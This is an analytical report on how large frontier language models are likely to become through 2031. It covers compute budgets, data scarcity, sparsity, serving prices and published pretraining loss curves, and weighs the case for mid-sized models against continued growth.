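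The share of compute spent on post-training, which is all training after pretraining, rose quickly in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024 most developers spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training worthwhile, and one estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months.

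At that rate, post-training would have caught up with pretraining by May 2025. Growth was probably somewhat slower, because in September 2025 Epoch AI still described post-training as close to dominating the budget but not yet there. Post-training therefore probably took up between a tenth and a half of the budget for the leading reasoning models of 2025. There is no comparable estimate for 2026, and McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most Claude models covers pretraining and reinforcement learning together. A share of about half is a reasonable assumption for 2026, because growth of tenfold every four months had to end once post-training took up most of the budget.

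GPT-5 illustrates the effect on size. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. By the square-root rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third the size.

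OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to its larger model, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long. Each experiment runs the model through many practice tasks, which takes more time and compute on a large model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, and probably used less compute on the final run than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI regarded this as temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more. Once the post-training methods are mature, the main remaining reason to choose a small model is that generating text with it costs less.

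### What a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost to use

Erdil estimated in 2024 that a scaled-up GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens and write only 10 to 20 tokens a second. That price is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

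Nesov projects far lower prices for a larger model. In 2028, a model with 240 trillion parameters would cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. The calculation starts from Claude Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and which Nesov assumed to have 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model would have 7.9 trillion active parameters, about six times as many. Each operation would cost 1.8 times less on Nvidia's Rubin chips than on the GB200, because a Rubin die does 3.5 times the arithmetic but its data-centre time costs only about 1.9 times as much. The input price would therefore be about 3.3 times that of Mythos 5, or $33, and the output price is five times the input price.

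Nesov's price per total parameter is about 44 times lower than Erdil's. Higher sparsity accounts for a factor of nearly four. If GPT-4 had 8x sparsity, as Nesov assumes, a scaled-up copy with 100 trillion parameters would use about 12.5 trillion of them per token, while Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model at 30x sparsity would use 8 trillion. The move to Rubin accounts for a further factor of 1.8.

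That leaves a factor of about six, part of which comes from the older hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, 100 trillion parameters take up 50 terabytes, which would fill more than 40 of the eight-chip H200 servers of 2024, joined by slow links. The 240-trillion model takes up 120 terabytes, which would roughly fill one of the Kyber racks Nesov expected. The rest of the gap probably comes from the methods, since Erdil estimated a cost from the hardware up, while Nesov scaled an existing price.

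Nesov's price depends heavily on the starting point. If Mythos 5 has only 0.9 trillion active parameters, as the lower compute figure for the Claude models suggests, the same method gives about $245 per million output tokens. Starting instead from Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, gives about $630 if K3 runs on chips similar to the GB200. The estimate also assumes racks that Nvidia may not ship until 2028 or later. But Nesov thinks Anthropic may keep more than 70% of the Mythos 5 price as gross margin, in which case the cost behind the $165 price would be below $50.

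Even $630 is about a fifth of Erdil's figure, so running costs are a weaker argument against models with at least 100 trillion parameters than they seemed in 2024. Such a model would still cost several times as much per token as anything widely sold today.

### Current prices and why developers sell several sizes

The table lists prices per million tokens from autumn 2026. The rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from OpenAI's price list, and those for GPT-6 Luna come from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). CloudZero, which sells cloud cost-tracking software, reports that Astra costs the same as Claude Fable 5.1. The Gemini price comes from 黄 (2026), *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* ("Google retakes first place among large models, but Wall Street isn't impressed").

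| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $3 | $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The top price has barely changed since GPT-4, which cost $60 per million output tokens, although today's flagships are probably larger. Price is a poor guide to both size and quality. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a widely used index of model quality when Google announced it in October, at a fifth of Astra's price.

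OpenAI's three GPT-6 models span a hundredfold range in price. One reason to sell several models is that each has its own T. A model that answers billions of simple requests should be small and heavily over-trained, while one that handles a few difficult jobs can stay closer to the training optimum. A single model would be too expensive for the simple requests or too weak for the difficult ones.

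Since October, according to Rijo, Google has limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of three models they could use before, and consumers need a paid plan for Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's larger models.

The price also has to cover the cost of training, which adds less per token the more the model is used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. Spread over 10 trillion tokens, that would add $50 to the price of every million tokens, but over 1,000 trillion tokens it would add 50 cents. A developer can also use a large model to train smaller ones, so the large model can be worth building even if few customers pay for it directly.

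Customers can also pay less by waiting longer. According to CloudZero, OpenAI halves Astra's rates for requests sent in batches or at low priority, which the chips can process in larger groups.

Customers ultimately care about the cost of a finished task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found that Astra cost less than half as much per coding task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score. OpenAI attributes Astra's low cost per task to training it to finish work in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. A larger model can therefore be worth its higher price per token if it makes fewer mistakes. At Nesov's $165 per million output tokens, the 240-trillion-parameter model would match Astra's cost per task if it needed less than a third as many tokens. Its provider could also charge more for work that Astra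 cannot do.

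## A year-by-year projection to 2031 under all the limits together

Nesov projects the size of the largest model of each year up to 2031, and the 240-trillion-parameter model priced above is the 2028 entry. For each year, Nesov estimates pretraining compute, works out the number of active parameters, adjusts it for the scarcity of text, and multiplies by an assumed sparsity to get total parameters. Nesov then checks that the model would fit on the hardware of the time.

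### From power to compute

A run's compute follows from the electric power a company can give it:

C = power × compute dies per gigawatt × speed per die × utilisation × duration

Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) has two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Nesov assumes that every run lasts three months, uses 8-bit arithmetic and reaches 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. For the 2027 model, one gigawatt powers about 800,000 Blackwell dies, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for three months (7.9 million seconds), they do about 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

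| Model year | Company's fleet a year earlier | Power for the run | Chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 to 2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 3 to 4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

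The early fleet sizes come from statements about Anthropic and OpenAI, and the later ones from SemiAnalysis's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity. From 2027 on, each training run uses between a quarter and a third of the company's fleet.

### The split rule for scarce text

Nesov assumes 120 training tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. For 2026, N = √(C/(6r)) gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion tokens, which is within the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes developers have. Every later model needs more than 200 trillion.

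Let s be the number of tokens the model needs divided by the number of unique tokens available. Nesov's rule multiplies the active parameters by √s and makes √s passes over the text. Compute stays the same, because

6 · (N · √s) · (U · √s) = 6 · N · U · s = C

For 2028, the steps are:

1. Dividing 2 × 10²⁸ by 6 × 240 and taking the square root gives 3.7 trillion active parameters.
2. At 240 tokens per parameter, that model needs about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply.
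3. The square root of 4.5 is 2.1, so the model grows to 7.9 trillion active parameters and makes 2.1 passes over the text.
4. At 30x sparsity, 7.9 trillion active parameters means about 240 trillion in total.

Combining the steps gives a single formula for any year in which text is short:

N = (C/6)^(3/4) / (r^(1/4) · U^(1/2))

Model size now grows as C^0.75 instead of C^0.5, so an error in the compute estimate matters more than it would with unlimited text. The assumed ratio of tokens to parameters matters much less, since halving it raises the size by only 19%.

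### The projection and what limits each year

The hardware ceilings in the table are Nesov's estimates for serving each user at 80 tokens a second. The 2031 row reuses the 2030 ceiling because Nesov did not estimate a later one.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Passes | Active parameters | Total parameters | Ceiling on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 21 to 28 trillion |
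| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.9 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,770 trillion |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 3.1 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,950 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,950 trillion |

In 2026 only compute limits the size of the model. In 2024 memory was the tighter limit, because a compute-optimal model would have had about 4.2 trillion total parameters and servers could hold only 1.3 trillion. Memory matters again in 2027. A model with 30x sparsity would need 96 trillion parameters, more than four Rubin racks can hold at that speed, so Nesov keeps 8x sparsity for that year. From 2028 compute is the main limit, and the shortage of text makes the models larger than they would otherwise be.

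Total parameters grow about 22-fold between 2026 and 2028, but growth in compute contributes only a factor of 3.9. The move from 8x to 30x sparsity contributes a factor of 2.7, after allowing for the higher ratio of tokens to parameters, and the correction for scarce text contributes a factor of 2.1.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows total parameters when one assumption changes and the rest stay as Nesov set them.

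| Assumption changed | 2028 total | 2031 total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 40 trillion unique tokens | 530 trillion | 3,200 trillion |
| 400 trillion unique tokens | 170 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 2,400 trillion unique tokens | 110 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 8x sparsity | 75 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 20% utilisation, or half the power | 140 trillion | 850 trillion |
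| Whole shortfall met by more passes | 110 trillion | 370 trillion |
| Whole shortfall met by a larger model | 500 trillion | 5,500 trillion |

The table's three alternatives for the amount of unique text run from the size of the largest disclosed datasets to the top of Epoch AI's range without repeated passes. More text makes the projected models smaller. A developer with only 40 trillion tokens would want a 2028 model larger than even Nesov's hardware ceiling allows.

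The jump to 30x sparsity greatly increases total parameters but has little effect on the arithmetic per token. At 8x, the 2028 model would have 9.4 trillion active parameters instead of 7.9 trillion, but its total of 75 trillion would fit on four ordinary Rubin racks. Nesov accepts that high sparsity helps less when text is scarce. The case for 30x in 2028 also relied on Nvidia's Kyber rack, which SemiAnalysis expects to arrive late. If four Rubin Ultra racks hold only 110 trillion parameters, the same method gives a sparsity of about 12x.

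Nesov thinks other hardware could replace Kyber by the end of 2028. Google's TPU v8i, for example, comes in groups with 295 terabytes of memory, enough for a 240-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits if delays between chips are small. A company could also run a larger model by accepting slower output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses a minimum of 35 tokens a second per user, and at that speed ten chained Rubin racks could hold about 207 trillion parameters, before allowing for delays between chips.

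**Power.** Nesov gives the 2030 run 7 gigawatts, close to the 8 gigawatts in Epoch AI's central case. But Nesov's run uses a quarter of a 28-gigawatt fleet, while Epoch AI's uses most of a 10-gigawatt fleet. If fleets grow only as fast as Epoch AI expected in 2024 and companies keep three quarters of them for other work, the 2030 run would have about 2.5 gigawatts, and its model would have about 360 trillion total parameters instead of 790 trillion.

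The early part of Nesov's path agrees with OpenAI's own expectations for 2027. The later part requires investors to keep financing the growth.

The 40% utilisation figure matches what Meta achieved with 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1. The 2029 run would use nearly 3 million dies, probably at several sites, and nobody has shown that such a run can be as efficient. Runs of two months instead of three would cut model size by a further 26%.

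Whether training uses 8-bit arithmetic could matter more than either. Blackwell chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Rubin does them 4.4 times as fast. If the largest models still need 16-bit training in 2029, that year's run falls from 8 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP and its model from 650 to about 220 trillion parameters. In the December reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models in 16-bit.

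### The split rule against experiments on repeated text

Nesov based the even split loosely on a May 2026 paper, probably the one by Lovelace and colleagues. Experiments with a fixed stock of text support a wide range of splits. The table compares how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Evidence | Growth of the best model size |
|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, fitted to models of 23 to 361 million parameters | C^0.52 |
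| Chai and Xiong, separate runs with models of up to 2 billion | C^0.70 |
| Nesov's split rule | C^0.75 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | about C^1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | faster than C^1 |

In the first row, the best number of training tokens per parameter hardly changes, so extra passes make up nearly the whole shortfall. Chai and Xiong found that extra passes stop being worthwhile at roughly the point where a repeated token adds half as much as a new one. They put that point at 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 passes, or about five for Nesov's 2031 model, which makes 3.9 passes.

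With strong weight decay, the law from Lovelace and colleagues put all extra compute into model size. For 500 million unique tokens, it recommended four passes over the data at both compute levels, with 830 million parameters at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.5 billion at 3 × 10¹⁹. Splitting extra compute evenly between model size and passes is therefore a reasonable middle choice, though none of these experiments comes near frontier scale.

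Another scaling law implies far fewer passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a cap on how much repeating text can help, based on models of 14 to 600 million parameters. The cap falls as models grow and as unique text per parameter grows, and the paper concludes that four passes suit only models of about 3 billion parameters. Extended to Nesov's 2028 model, the fit implies that unlimited repetition would help only as much as about 7% more unique text. The best choice would then be close to a single pass and 500 trillion total parameters.

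That extrapolation covers a 13,000-fold increase in model size, and Chai and Xiong dispute its direction. They directly compared runs on repeated text with runs on new text and found that repeated tokens are worth more when a model has more training tokens per parameter. They argue that inferring the value of repeated tokens from a fitted law, as Qin and colleagues do, turns small errors in the fit into large errors in the value. The direct comparison is more convincing, but the two teams used different weight decay, which could explain part of the disagreement.

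Sparsity could be a bigger problem for the later years. Nesov applies the split rule to active parameters, but Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that the damage from repetition tracked total parameters in small sparse models. Chai and Xiong did not test sparse models, so their experiments don't show which count to use in their formula for the added loss, 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte with z = (R − 1) · N/U. For the 2031 model, the formula gives 0.013 if N is the active count and about 0.5 if N is the total. The second figure, which no developer would accept, is about half the entire loss of the small models in their experiments.

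For 2028 the formula gives only 0.027 even with the total count, so this uncertainty matters much more for the 2031 entry. A developer who faced the larger penalty could choose lower sparsity or make fewer passes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists changing the regularisation as another use of extra compute, which the split rule leaves out.

### Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a thirteenth of Nesov's figure for that year's largest run. At 120 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 370 billion active parameters and, at 8x sparsity, 3 trillion in total. A model of that size needs only 45 trillion training tokens, so the supply of text is not a limit.

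The next table divides every year's compute by 13 and leaves Nesov's other assumptions alone.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Nesov's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 0.37 trillion | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 trillion | 6.4 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 trillion | 35 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 98 trillion | 650 trillion |
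| 2030 | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 115 trillion | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 7.0 trillion | 210 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The gap in total parameters widens from about 3.6-fold in 2026 to 6.8-fold in 2031, because model size depends more strongly on compute once text is scarce. The gap in compute stays 13-fold throughout.

The lower path is probably too low for the largest models, since Mythos 5 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that used little compute for its 2026 runs could also catch up quickly, because its fleet could handle a much larger run. But if reinforcement learning took half of the 10²⁶ FLOP, pretraining would support only about 260 billion active and 2.1 trillion total parameters.

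Nesov has lowered one later entry. Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov now expects it to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from 6 × 10²⁷. At 8x sparsity, that much compute gives a model with 12 trillion total parameters at 120 tokens per active parameter, or 16 trillion at the 60 tokens Nesov now prefers. Both are about half the 30 trillion in the original projection.

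### Erdil's case for smaller models

Erdil guessed in 2024 that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters than with one of 100 trillion. Nesov's largest model passes 100 trillion in 2028, but comparing total parameters exaggerates the disagreement. Nesov's models do not use as many parameters per token as Erdil's scaled-up GPT-4 until 2029, and Nesov's 2026 entry is at the top of Erdil's preferred range.

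Erdil's argument also depended on a very high price per token. Nesov has since calculated lower prices from the chip time each token needs. With a gross margin of 70% and conversations of up to a million tokens, the 2028 model would cost $70 per million output tokens and the 2031 model $150, both below the $165 that came from scaling up Mythos 5's price. The price rises more slowly than model size because, in long conversations, much of the cost is reading the KV cache, which Nesov assumes grows only as the square root of active parameters.

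At $70, the 2028 model would cost the same per task as a model priced at $50, today's top price, if it used about 30% fewer tokens. That is a modest requirement, but the $70 price assumes that 98% of tokens are input and that most of those come from a cache. The margin would be much smaller on work with more output.

Even when serving is cheaper, a developer with heavy traffic still saves money by over-training a small model. Nesov projects the largest model a company could train and serve at a good speed, while Erdil was guessing what most customers would choose, so both could be right. If compute follows the lower path from 10²⁶ FLOP, even the largest models stay within Erdil's range through 2027 and do not pass 100 trillion parameters until 2030.

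## Whether frontier pretraining will keep moving to larger models

Even the lowest path in the projection, which starts from 10²⁶ FLOP, assumes that developers will spend growing budgets on larger pretrained models. OpenAI did that with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then went back to a smaller model for GPT-5 in August. The square-root rule is a good guide to the size of future products if this return to a smaller model was temporary; otherwise, it mostly describes models that developers could build but will choose not to.

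### GPT-4.5 and the retreat that followed

OpenAI's convention is to raise the GPT number by one for each hundredfold increase in training compute, so GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI had no single cluster large enough for the run. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team had to spread the run over several clusters and could not reuse GPT-4's training software unchanged. The team also said data had begun to limit some parts of the work more than compute did.

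OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for the model. The output price was at least ten times GPT-4o's and is three times GPT-6 Astra's today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "a different kind of intelligence", but many observers thought the improvement did not justify the price.

Some took the result as a sign that scaling had stalled. A month before the release, Caputo (2025) had already written in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the pretraining approach "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to long reasoning at answer time instead. Another reading is that GPT-4.5 was a sound pretrained model released too early. OpenAI had not given it the reasoning training that made its smaller o1 model so strong, and the GB200 racks that could have served it quickly were not yet available.

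According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of time, which supports the second reading. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, not only OpenAI's, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some developers used more, including Meta for Llama 4 Behemoth, but that model did not clearly beat its rivals.

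Epoch AI expected the pattern to end because tripling post-training compute adds little to the total when post-training takes 1% of the compute budget, but nearly triples the total once it takes most of the budget. In September 2025 it therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless good pretraining text or practice tasks ran short.

OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast that it would exceed GPT-4.5's. Exceeding it would take a large run, since Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could reach the frontier that year without a run of record size. The forecast was about total compute, so GPT-6 could have met it and still be smaller than GPT-4.5 if OpenAI spent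 the increase on reinforcement learning.

### The published loss curves

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict. The essay included the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of training. This gave outsiders their first direct view of pretraining at a closed company. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the same kind of loss curve for Anthropic.

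The table's last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Most of the figures come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models").

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
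| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
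| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The index scores are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public settings.

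Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's curve as nearly flat for the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and improving steeply since GPT-5.3. On this reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the one exception. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

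Anthropic's loss curve bends much less. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.023 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5.5. The fall looks sharp only when the unreleased models are included. It was about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, to the November internal model. A company's newest internal model is always ahead of its newest product, so a line that ends on an internal model overstates the speed-up. But even at a constant yearly fall, each further reduction in loss takes more effective compute than the last.

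The figures also allow a rough test of GPT-4.5. Under the re-estimated DeepMind constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 below GPT-4's. If that were a third of GPT-4's loss above the floor, the floor would be about 0.81, but OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.732. GPT-4.5 therefore improved less than a tenfold scale-up should have, even before counting two years of better algorithms. DeepMind fitted its constants to web text, not code, so this comparison is only suggestive.

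Without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o on the index, so the larger model did help. But o1, which had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scored 15.5 points above it, and o3 scored 22 points above it. Both readings of GPT-4.5 are partly right. The run seems to have gone worse than planned, and reinforcement learning was the better use of additional spending in 2025.

### What the curves leave open

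Both companies plotted loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining still works, but would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. When loss is plotted only against dates, a fall could come from a larger model, more text, better text or a better training method.

Loss does not always track model size on these curves. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, yet Erdil estimates that GPT-4o had about an eighth as many parameters. OpenAI apparently used more than a year of improvements to make the model smaller rather than to lower its loss. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than Fable 5, which is three months older and probably larger.

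The drop in loss since GPT-4o can't be converted into compute either, because the conversion depends on the loss floor, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. With DeepMind's constants, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^−0.18, where C is compute. Going from 0.904 to 0.761 would then take about 2.6 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, 35 times if it is 0.6, and almost 900 times if it is 0.7. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year gives about a 16-fold gain over those two and a half years. Better algorithms alone could therefore explain the whole drop or only a small part of it.

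In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a different explanation for the kink. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then used spare compute for a series of larger runs. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for one or two runs if each takes three to four months, as outsiders usually assume. gw presents this as the default explanation that others have to improve on, not as established fact. It fits GPT-4.5's weak performance and Anthropic's much smoother curve. If it is right, part of the steep fall is a one-time catch-up that OpenAI can't repeat in 2027.

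Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI's test text is code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did, so they can get better at predicting the test text without getting better at predicting text in general. Raschka likewise expects some of the gains to come from choosing how much code to include. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each point on the graph noisier. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape but does not rule it out.

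Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers indirect evidence on the code problem. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the study's main finding. OpenAI may have shifted its training mix more than the developers of these models did, so this evidence does not fully resolve the problem.

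Mowshowitz also raises a doubt about the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer one fits more text into each token, which raises the loss per token for an equally good model. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early part of the curve is too flat, and GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the curve suggests. The change in tokeniser would not explain the drop in 2026.

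### The case for mid-sized models

McCandlish credits much of Anthropic's recent progress to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it set no limit on the speed of its research. The developer would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but would not put it into one very large model.

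Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. That is about half the compute used to train GPT-3, and Magic puts the cost at around $500,000. By the square-root rule, a model trained with a fiftieth of the compute would be about a seventh of the size if the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same.

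Magic measured loss on data it had kept out of training, using bits per byte so that models with different tokenisers could be compared. It then fitted a scaling curve to its own runs and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival's loss.

| Test text | Compute saving against DeepSeek V4-Pro | Compute saving against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 47x |
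| Recent research papers | 45x | 35x |
| Worked solutions to private mathematics problems | 127x | 15x |

The savings vary widely between tests, so "50 times" is only a summary figure. Magic also chose its training text for coding and AI research, giving less weight to facts about notable people, local news and sport. A developer of general-purpose models could not make the same trade. Li found that factual knowledge depends on total parameters, which suggests that a much smaller, more efficient model would recall fewer facts.

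Patel and Han (2026) tested more broadly where efficiency comes from in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used scores on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined saving was about 44-fold in six years, or nearly a doubling of efficiency each year.

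Post-training also weakens the link between a model's quality and its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed over the same period. In Ivanov's sample, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier, so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining.

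The cost of running models also favors smaller ones. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to keep generation cheap. At a fixed training budget, a ratio 100 times higher makes the model ten times smaller. Nesov uses 120 tokens per parameter, only six times the Chinchilla ratio, so his active parameter counts would be about four times too large if the 100-fold figure were typical. Patel and Han give that figure, equivalent to 2,000 tokens per parameter, as an upper limit and do not say which models reach it, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's ratio of 670 is already about a third as high.

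### The case for continued growth

Under the square-root rule, the best model size depends only on the compute budget and the ratio of tokens to parameters. A better algorithm or cleaner text lowers the loss at that size, but it does not change the best size for a given budget unless it changes the ratio. If the ratio stays the same, models shrink only if the developer uses the efficiency gain to cut its compute budget. That makes sense for a company that wants to match last year's quality cheaply, but a frontier developer is trying to beat this year's rivals, who have the same algorithms or will have them soon.

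Magic's own behaviour supports this. After matching V4-Pro, it used ten times more compute, costing about $4 million, on a further run that beat every open-weight pretrained model it tested, and it describes its work as scaling to trillion-parameter models. It estimates that matching that run with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million. However, the last step brought smaller returns than earlier ones. On private code, the loss fell by 0.020 bits per byte between the runs that Magic labels 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, but by only 0.008 between 10²³ and 10²⁴. The labels give only the order of magnitude, so uneven spacing between the runs may explain some of the difference.

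Large training runs can also benefit from methods that do little for small models. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts compute 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. A developer that kept its runs small would gain little from such a method. The opposite also happens, as Magic found that many tricks that improve tiny models don't help big ones.

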